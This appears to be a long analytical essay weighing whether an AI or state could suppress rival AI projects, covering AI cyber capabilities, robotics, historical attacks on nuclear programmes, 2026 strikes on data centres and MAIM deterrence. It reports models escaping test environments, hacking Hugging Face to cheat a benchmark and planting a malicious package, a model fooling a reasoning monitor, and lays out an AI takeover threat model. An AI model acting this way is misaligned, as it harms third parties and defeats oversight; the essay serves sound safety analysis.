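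At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra could attack each of the 86 data centres in Epoch AI's tracker once for less than $15,000, so money would not be an obstacle, but reliability might be. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each site, the chance of getting into all 86 is about 1 per cent, and even at 99 per cent it is only 42 per cent. Twelve successes in a row would not be very surprising even if the true rate was 80 per cent. These figures assume that failures are independent, which they might not be, since one unknown flaw in widely used software could open dozens of sites at once. An attacker can also try again, although a failed attempt may warn the owner.

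AISI built Zero Energy for the test, but the security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on the easy challenges, 30 per cent on the medium ones and 39 per cent on the hard ones. It solved none in the top category, "Elite". It also discovered several zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. One of them let an attacker run commands on servers that used a widely deployed database.

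Irregular also found that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability as "Critical". A model meets that threshold if it can develop working zero-day attacks of every severity against many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported that rating for both models. The organisations may define "hardened" differently, or GPT-6.2 Astra may be more capable than its predecessor, which was the only one of the two that Irregular tested. Either way, the tests provide the least evidence about the rivals that would be hardest to stop, such as a secret laboratory inside a military network.

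### When tests reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta discovered that their models had broken into real systems during security tests (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several models had broken out of an isolated test environment and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models hacked the company to cheat on a benchmark, according to Kervin's *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (2026).

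Anthropic eventually found four incidents of its own. In each, Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, a research model realised that its target was real and stopped, although it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode.

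These cases show that a model can carry out a long operation against real organisations with nobody guiding it, but they are weak evidence about a campaign against prepared opponents. The victims had no reason to expect an attack from a laboratory's test, and the models were trying to solve an exercise, not gain lasting control or cause damage. Each of Anthropic's cases involved a single copy of Claude that made no attempt to coordinate with others or hide what it had done. So they don't show how well a thousand copies could work together in secret, as Bostrom's argument for a united AI requires.

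The time taken to notice incidents varied widely. AISI reports that on the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through an anonymity network, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. In a small number of runs, agents had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations about two months later. Anthropic found one of its incidents in August, seven months after it happened. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

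### Keeping access once defenders respond

After breaking into a rival's systems, a suppressor would also need to avoid detection, because a rival that discovers the intrusion can change its passwords, replace its software and warn everyone else. The little evidence available suggests that current models are worse at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51 per cent on evasion, so the newer model barely improved at it despite its other gains.

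AI monitors may be easier to deceive than people. Anthropic tested whether its new monitoring tools would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. One tool, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation convinced the monitor too. Another, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

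Defenders also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. In a two-week trial, AISI used several leading models to search a copy of its research platform and fixed several real problems. Software companies are doing the same on a much larger scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched over a thousand flaws in a month. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is fixed, even if they had been saving it for a worldwide strike.

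The NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless thinks that AI currently helps attackers more, because defenders can't use it as freely. This may be because an attacker whose AI makes a mistake usually loses little, while a defender whose AI shuts down the wrong machine may take the whole company offline. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November. None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were mostly exploiting neglected weaknesses faster and more cheaply than before.

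A rival AI developer has much more reason than an ordinary company to fix such weaknesses. It can also disconnect from the internet. The chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, so a cluster in one building can keep training offline. The owner would lose the income from remote customers, which a state could afford but a company might not survive for long. An attacker could still try to get in through the new software, spare parts and staff that the site needs, but this is slower than an attack over a network and usually requires people or equipment at the site.

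Even a successful intrusion may do only temporary damage. If an attacker erased a model's weights, the owner could restore them from a copy stored elsewhere. Quietly corrupting a training run might delay the owner by months, because the fault would be harder to notice. Attacking the cooling system could stop the chips, though well-designed equipment shuts down before it overheats. A suppressor would therefore want to attack every rival at once, before the first victim could warn the others, and then reach the buildings before their owners repaired the damage.

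### Finding and striking the remaining sites

Access to networks would help an AI find hidden sites. It could compare the records of chip dealers, electricity companies and building contractors with satellite pictures, and notice a factory that used more power than its stated products would require. Network access would help less against a state that kept such records on paper or on closed networks.

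Using force at a distance doesn't require better AI. Attackers used drones against data centres in 2026, and drones are now cheap and plentiful. Ukraine's president said in late 2024 that the country could make 4 million a year. Most of these are small and can fly tens of kilometres at best, so somebody has to launch them near the target. A government with long-range missiles doesn't need to get close. An AI acting alone would first have to buy, steal or take control of the weapons, and none of the 2026 tests or incidents involved anything like that.

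After a strike on a site, the owner can also return with new chips unless someone occupies the building. The fifth and sixth items on the list therefore depend on having many robots or people.

### What robots can do

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns visual input and instructions into robot movements. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots used this model, and a second one that kept track of the job, to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and place them in containers in the order the line needed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports a success rate of 96 per cent, but notes that the company did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line moved.

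Although a 96 per cent success rate is impressive for a robot, it is poor by factory standards. If the rate applies to each part and nobody corrects the errors, a robot has about a 13 per cent chance of handling 50 parts in a row without a mistake.

Results on other tasks vary much more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives the new model's scores as 93 per cent for closing a toolbox, 75 per cent for taking down a hanging mug and 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous baseline scored zero on the toolbox and sweeping tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the July model's results with a many-fingered hand. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent of the time at screwing one in, so a robot like that would be more useful for dismantling a data centre than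 for maintaining one.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that a version of its software could run on the robot itself and adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data. Both abilities would be useful to an AI enforcer. Its robots would not need a constant connection that an opponent could jam, and if it seized a warehouse of unfamiliar machines, it might learn to use them quickly, provided the machines could do the job at all.

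### How fast machines could multiply

The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, about as many as in each of the previous three years. The total in use grew by 9 per cent to 4.66 million, and at that rate it would double in about eight years. Most of these robots are arms fixed in one place that repeat a programmed movement, so they could not guard a building or search a warehouse for chips.

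More than half of the new robots went to China. Many of the humanoid bodies that Google's software might run on also come from there, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. An American suppressor would therefore have to build much of its robot industry at home before it could use robots against China, its main rival.

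If robots could build more robots, growth would be much faster. Suppose a suppressor has 10,000 robots that can do any factory job and wants 10 million, which takes ten doublings. Davidson expected an automated economy to double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, the suppressor would need about a decade. At one doubling a month, which might become possible after an intelligence explosion, it would need ten months. Even ten months is longer than most recent gaps between leading developers and their followers, who would be building robots too.

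Robot production is also limited by its slowest step. A factory might be able to double its output of limbs and motors every month, but each robot needs chips, and a chip factory takes years to build. An AI could design robots that used fewer or older chips, but it would still need to mine metal and generate electricity. An industrial project of that size would be visible to everyone it threatened.

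### Paying, persuading or commanding people

An AI might not need robots, because people already drive trucks, guard gates and repair power lines for pay. An AI that controlled a bank account could hire them through a company without telling them who they were working for. The chip smugglers easily found people in several countries who would break the law for a share of the profit.

There is little evidence so far of AI systems recruiting people. When Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, it tried to find money online to pay for one and failed. It then found a free email service that didn't require a number. This failure suggests the system is some way from being able to fund an army, although Anthropic's test gave it no money to start with. At present, it is more common for people to enlist AI systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)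 describes operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people tried to use Claude for hacking, fraud and influence campaigns. Anthropic disrupted these operations, as any company that controls its model can do. An AI acting on its own would first have to escape its developer's control, and would then need its own chips and electricity.

Large organisations of people also leak. If each of 1,000 people involved has a one in 1,000 chance of informing on the plan in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With 10,000 people it is practically certain. An AI could reduce the risk by telling each person very little, since a guard at a warehouse in Johor, for example, doesn't need to know why the warehouse matters. This works well for preparing an attack, but once data centres start failing all over the world, the guards will be able to guess what they are involved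 in.

After that the enforcer needs obedience more than secrecy. Fifty people at each of 1,000 sites would make a force of 50,000. If one in 1,000 of them changed sides each year, 50 people could let chips through a gate or ignore a locked room. Some would have relatives in the countries they were policing, and rival projects could offer them a great deal of money. The inspectors would be the most dangerous, because anyone who understands AI well enough to recognise a secret training run can probably help organise one.

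Unlike any human ruler so far, an AI could read every message its agents sent and talk to each of them every day with little effort, and so catch many of the disloyal ones early. Police states have achieved a lot with much cruder methods. However, they controlled territory, courts and prisons before they could watch everyone, and many still fell when soldiers refused to fire.

A government can order soldiers to occupy a site, pay them from taxes and punish them if they desert, so it needs neither robots nor secrecy about who is in charge. But its soldiers can't occupy a site in a country able to keep them out, and its officers may refuse an order that risks nuclear war. An AI acting alone would have to take control of such a government or spend years building a substitute for one. Until robots can do most of the physical work, the people the AI depends on will be able to stop it by quitting.

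## Historical attacks on rival programmes and the 2026 strikes on data centres

Nobody has yet tried to stop all rival AI development, but governments have tried several times to keep a rival from getting nuclear weapons. The United States was in the best position to stop its rivals, because for about four years it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

### The American atomic monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first bomb test in July 1945 to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. American forces could have done much less with the monopoly than most people assumed. According to declassified figures, the stockpile held 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Assembling an early bomb took several dozen people about two days, and for most of the period only a few dozen aircraft could carry one.

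In May 1949, a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee didn't expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

Some people wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it had no atomic bomb. Dialogue Review notes that they came from both left and right and included the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. But the United States knew too little about the Soviet bomb project to aim a limited strike at it. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

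The United States also tried to negotiate. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would have controlled uranium mines and nuclear plants everywhere. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. According to Dialogue Review, Stalin also saw that the Western countries could easily outvote his side. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. Soviet physicists had started up their first reactor five days before the commission's vote.

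General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore. This is the closest historical parallel to the export controls on chips. A shortage of uranium did hold back the Soviet project more than anything else, but the Soviet Union mined poorer ore at home and better ore in Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

The Soviet Union also had help from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. Soviet scientists still had to check the stolen design, build reactors and produce the plutonium. In 1951 they tested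 a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

Historians disagree about whether the United States could have made its nuclear monopoly permanent. Harry Borowski's *A Hollow Threat* (1982) describes an air force so short of trained crews, suitable aircraft and bombs that it could not have carried out its own war plans for much of the period. George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), takes seriously the possibility that the United States could have kept its monopoly. He treats American restraint as a puzzle, since the Soviet Union couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons and American factories kept making more bombs. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* adds that American officials discussed preventive war well into the 1950s, and much more seriously than people later remembered.

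Much of this disagreement depends on the year. In 1946 the United States had nine bombs, too few to destroy the Soviet project. By about 1949 it had enough to devastate the Soviet Union, but its monopoly was ending. Even after winning a war, it would have had to inspect or occupy the world's largest country for decades, and watch Britain and France as well. Permanent suppression was perhaps possible, but only through another world war and an occupation that few Americans would have supported.

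Bostrom argues that an AI would lack human inhibitions, but this would remove only some of these obstacles. Even a completely ruthless AI would have had nine bombs in 1946 and would not have known where to drop them. It would have done better than the Americans if it could have found its targets and built weapons much faster than they did.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Later attackers have mostly gone after a few buildings at a time.

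| Attack | Means | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli jets bombed a reactor | Disputed | Started a secret enrichment programme |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israeli jets bombed a reactor | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site and denied everything |
| Natanz, Iran, about 2009–10 | The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges | None to about two years | Replaced the machines and kept enriching |
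| Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran, 2025 | Israeli and American air and missile strikes | A few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |
| Iran, 2026 | A much wider American and Israeli air campaign | Unknown | Attacked targets across the Gulf |

Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it was running. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the raid prompted Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. The political scientist Dan Reiter cites figures of about 400 staff in Iraq's nuclear programme before the attack and 7,000 later. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years afterwards. Both claims can be true, because Braut-Hegghammer also found that Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, though by 1991 it was close to being able to build a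 bomb.

The Gulf War then showed how much an attacker can miss. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began. UN inspectors later found more than 20. The inspectors dismantled what the bombers had missed, but only because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in.

Israel's attack on Syria's reactor is the clearest success. Syria had only one reactor, built with North Korean help, and no known way to replace it. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for more than ten years, so the Syrian government could pretend that nothing important had happened and had less reason to retaliate. The civil war that began in 2011 would probably have stopped any attempt to rebuild, so it is hard to say how much of the lasting effect came from the bombing.

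Stuxnet, a far less visible attack, changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. American officials later spoke of a delay of up to two years, but Ivanka Barzashka found in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's enrichment capacity grew over the same period. She argued that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix. Stuxnet lost most of its value in 2010, when security researchers found it and published how it worked. A similar attack on a training run might also work until the owner noticed.

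In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. American bombers then dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, which lies under a mountain, and on Natanz. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. Before the attack, international inspectors had counted about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The strikes destroyed a lot of equipment, but afterwards the inspectors could no longer say where the uranium was.

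Eight months later, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again, this time in a war with much broader aims. By July 2026, according to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, American strikes had hit Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction. The war's effect on the nuclear programme will be hard to separate from its other effects on the country.

### Do such attacks delay a programme or speed it up?

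In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann found that some attacks on nuclear programmes since the Second World War gained time and others achieved little. An attack helps most when the target depends on one thing it can't easily replace, as Syria did, and least when the target has people who know how to start again.

Disabling even one irreplaceable site may take several attacks. In February 1943, Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the heavy-water equipment at Vemork, which supplied Germany's nuclear research. The plant was producing again within months. American bombers hit it that November, and when the Germans tried to move the remaining heavy water to Germany, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The campaign in German-occupied Norway took a year, and Germany was far from building a bomb in any case.

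It is hard to learn much more from so few cases, partly because attackers don't choose their targets at random. In an earlier study covering 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear programmes of countries they had recently fought. Those countries already had strong reasons to want a bomb, so one that works harder after an attack might have done so anyway. Attackers are also more likely to go ahead when they expect to succeed, which biases the evidence in the other direction.

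A delay can still be valuable. A ten-year delay was enough to stop Iraq, because a war that nobody had planned in 1981 ended its programme. An AI system trying to stop its rivals might need a delay of only a few months if it had a short but decisive lead. But none of these attacks removed the target's ability to try again, and only the inspectors in Iraq came close to doing so.

### The 2026 strikes on data centres

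Until 2026, no country was known to have deliberately bombed a commercial data centre. Accounts of the 2026 strikes differ on several dates, and Iranian claims are the only evidence for some of the attacks.

| Date | Target | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Iranian drones hit them directly | Amazon confirmed it |
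| 1 March | An Amazon data centre in Bahrain | A drone struck close by | Amazon confirmed it |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah's data centre, Tehran | A missile destroyed the building | Press reports |
| 1 April | A telecoms headquarters in Bahrain that hosts Amazon systems | An Iranian strike started a fire | Bahrain confirmed a fire at an unnamed company |
| 2 April | An Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iran claimed an attack | Iranian state media only |
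| 6 April | Sharif University's computing centre, Tehran | An air strike destroyed servers | The university, and reporters at the site |
| 21 July | Amazon's data centre in Bahrain | Iran claimed hits by cruise missiles | Neither Amazon nor Bahrain confirmed it |

The first strikes on data centres came soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* and an analysis from Georgia Tech both put them before dawn. But 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the status page of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which recorded objects striking a data centre and starting a fire at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. AWS's record is probably more reliable. The before-dawn timing may come from misreading its Pacific time as local time.

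The fire brigade cut the power while it fought the fire. The Stack reports that AWS took nearly 36 hours to name the cause and then described structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that online banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

AWS had designed its network to survive the loss of a building. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that each region has at least three zones, some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other. If one fails, the others take over its work. This protects against fires and power cuts, which rarely strike two zones on the same day. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) says the outage was so large because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

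Two later dates have caused confusion. On 30 April, AWS told customers that repairing the earlier damage would take several months, but Goldman's CNN report, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, gives that as the date of an initial attack on the Bahrain site. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* describes reports of another disruption in late March, which AWS did not list as a new event.

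The attack of 1 April is better documented. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites Bahrain's interior ministry on the fire and a *Financial Times* source on the damage to Amazon. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) identifies the site as the headquarters of Batelco, a telecoms company. The next day, the Revolutionary Guard claimed an attack on an Amazon centre in Bahrain, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. AWS lost a second Bahraini zone in April, which took its whole Bahrain region offline.

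w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran said its July missiles had destroyed what was left of the AWS infrastructure there, in retaliation for the strikes on Darkhovin. Goldman cites satellite images showing extensive damage. But BTW's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* points out that the Bahrain region was already down, so the claimed attack caused no measurable new outage.

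AWS's forecasts got worse over time. On 3 March, it reported progress on recovery in the UAE, but by 30 April it expected repairs to take months. On 15 September, it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work continues on the other two UAE zones and that AWS will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

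By then, most customers had moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying whatever they could still reach. AWS had suspended billing in both damaged regions while repairs continued, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

### Strikes on Iranian computing

Iran lost data centres too. On 11 March, a missile destroyed the digital security centre of the state-run Bank Sepah, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that the bank pays the salaries of most of Iran's military, and that an apparent cyberattack had disrupted its services the day before. Goldman says the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's strikes. Georgia Tech says that either American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile at Bank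 Sepah.

The 6 April strike on Sharif University of Technology is the nearest thing so far to an attack on a rival AI project. The university's president wrote that a "direct US-Israeli airstrike" had destroyed servers and decades of research data. The data centre supported Iran's national AI platform, according to state media cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Hearst reports in Middle East Eye that the blast damaged buildings housing an AI centre. A professor told visiting reporters that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

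But none of this shows that the attackers were trying to stop Iranian AI. About 30 Iranian universities came under attack in the war, and Israel said its targets there were military. Iran was also far behind the leading AI developers before the war.

Iran's motives had even less to do with AI. RUSI thinks it very likely that Iran deliberately targeted the UAE data centres, but very unlikely that it knew whether they held any military data. A contractor quoted in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* says AWS keeps sensitive American military work in the United States. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to scare off investors, disrupt daily life and pressure America's allies. Georgia Tech adds that Iran may have hit the data centres because they were easy targets.

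### What the strikes cost and what survived

A data centre is a large building with fragile equipment outside it, so an attacker can disable it without reaching the chips. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that knocking out some of the chillers can take the whole site offline.

Good air defences make an attack more expensive, but not by much. The UAE and Bahrain shot down the vast majority of the thousands of missiles and drones that Iran sent. If defenders stop 95 per cent of drones and an attacker sends 50 at a site, the chance that at least one gets through is 92 per cent. Fifty of Iran's Shahed drones would cost $1.75 million at $35,000 each, which is in the middle of the usual estimates. Sending 50 at each of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's tracker would cost about $150 million, while one gigawatt of data centre capacity costs around $44 billion.

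The attacker also has to get the drones within range of the data centres. Iran was firing at neighbours across the Gulf, whereas most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. In June 2025, Ukraine got around the problem of distance by smuggling 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launching them near air bases, but the operation took a year and a half to prepare. Doing the same in several nuclear-armed countries at once would be much harder, and each country would have reason to retaliate.

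Amazon's customers lost far less than the damage to the buildings would suggest. They permanently lost only data that had no copy outside the places that were hit. An AI developer that kept its weights in a single data centre could lose them the same way if that centre were damaged, while a developer with a copy elsewhere would need only enough chips to carry on.

Those chips might be hard to find. Spare AI capacity is already scarce, as an AWS partner complains in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Amazon's customers were able to move because the rest of its worldwide network was intact. If Iran had hit every region on the same day, those customers would have had nowhere to go. The Gulf strikes are therefore much less reassuring about a simultaneous worldwide attack than about regional ones.

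The strikes on data centres had no visible effect on progress at the frontier of AI. The leading developers released record-setting models throughout the year, and Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

The continuing danger of attack may have held back data centres more than the damage itself. Six months after the first strikes, AWS still couldn't say when its Gulf regions would reopen. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that OpenAI had yet to sign a lease for its share of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the UAE, although that delay may have other causes. Insurers are charging more or refusing cover. A suppressor that could threaten every region this way might prevent a lot of building with few strikes. The threat would also encourage people to hide their data centres. The UAE is considering putting them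 underground, much as Iran put Fordow under a mountain.

### Where AI differs from uranium enrichment

Iran enriched uranium at two main sites, while AI compute is spread over a great many, which makes AI the harder target in that respect. But chip factories are more concentrated than data centres, and countries that can't make their own chips depend on them as Syria depended on North Korea. Destroying TSMC's plants would do more lasting harm to most AI projects than destroying the same number of data centres, but it would also cut off the attacker's own supply of chips.

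Large data centres are easier to spot than enrichment plants. Centrifuges use little electricity and fit inside a tunnel, whereas a gigawatt data centre needs power lines and has to get rid of its heat. Small clusters are not so easy to spot, and unlike enrichment plants, they leave no radioactive traces for inspectors to collect.

Enriched uranium takes months or years to produce, so if an attacker destroys or seizes the only stock, the owner has to start again. The owner of an AI model, however, can copy its weights in hours. The inspectors who lost track of Iran's uranium knew how much they were looking for, but nobody could say how many copies of a stolen or hidden model existed.

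Rebuilding an AI programme could take more or less time than rebuilding a nuclear one. A rival with money and willing suppliers could quickly buy replacements for 10,000 lost chips and install them in an existing building. Scher and colleagues estimate that a rival cut off from those suppliers might need a decade or more, which is as long as the highest estimates of the delay caused by the raid on Osirak.

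The number of chips a rival needs for a given AI result also falls as efficiency improves, whereas the amount of material needed for a nuclear weapon hardly changes. International inspectors assume that someone could make a bomb from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and a country that is a few kilograms short stays short until it enriches more. If AI efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a project that lost five-sixths of its chips could get the same result from the remaining sixth a year later.

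## How states would respond to a bid for AI monopoly

Israel bombed reactors to keep weaker neighbours from catching up. A state losing a race for superintelligence would instead have reason to attack the leader, before the lead became permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, builds a theory of deterrence on this idea. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

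Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other. As Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the theory assumes that the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. Every other state would lose if that happened, or if the leader couldn't control its superintelligence, since the AI would then threaten everyone. On this view, rivals have no reason to wait for the leader to build one.

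The rival would therefore sabotage the project, and it could choose from increasingly aggressive methods. It would begin by spying. It could then use insiders or hackers to quietly spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally use bombs or missiles. Wrecking a project costs much less than matching it, so a state with no hope of winning the race could still stop another from winning. A leading state that understood this would not attempt a monopoly, and MAIM thus predicts that no state would complete a bid for one.

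To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed that governments build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and tell each other how they would escalate.

The policy researcher Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three claims. He uses the example of an American lead, though he thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it can't compete in AI. The claims are that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and that the United States will then back down. He gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the ones before it hold. Multiplying them out gives four outcomes:

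| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States carries on | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

The numbers are one analyst's judgement. The other 75 per cent may include cases in which China is calm because it is keeping up and there is no monopoly to prevent, so it is not the leader's chance of a monopoly. The 17 per cent covers the most dangerous cases, in which two nuclear powers are already attacking or resisting each other and neither has given way.

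### Seeing the bid and drawing a line

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. Satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing, and developers don't release all their best models.

Delaney thinks China would probably notice an American intelligence explosion, because it has capable spies, American companies are unlikely to keep them out, and the explosion would probably last months or years. China might miss a much faster explosion, and the United States might never get far enough ahead to matter during a much slower one.

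China could still misjudge what it saw, and its government won't bomb anyone to prevent superintelligence if it doesn't believe in it. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and spies can't report what an unprecedented technology will do once it exists. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

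Even a government that believed in it would have to decide when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies the assumption on which this depends. There must be some level of progress that outsiders can detect and at which stopping the project still prevents smarter-than-human AI. (The piece gives its author's view, MIRI notes, and not the institute's.)

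Such a level is hard to find. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on certain research tasks between March and October 2026, but that rise would not have helped China decide where to draw a line. A leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Delaney replies that deterrence can work without an exact line. Russia, for example, doesn't know precisely what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and is more careful as a result. Delaney adds that a rival can show where its line is by starting with small attacks and increasing them, which leaves time to negotiate. But gradual escalation depends on slow progress. If the decisive phase lasted three weeks, the rival might have to skip most of the smaller attacks, and the leader's first clear warning would be something close to an act of war.

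### What sabotage can achieve

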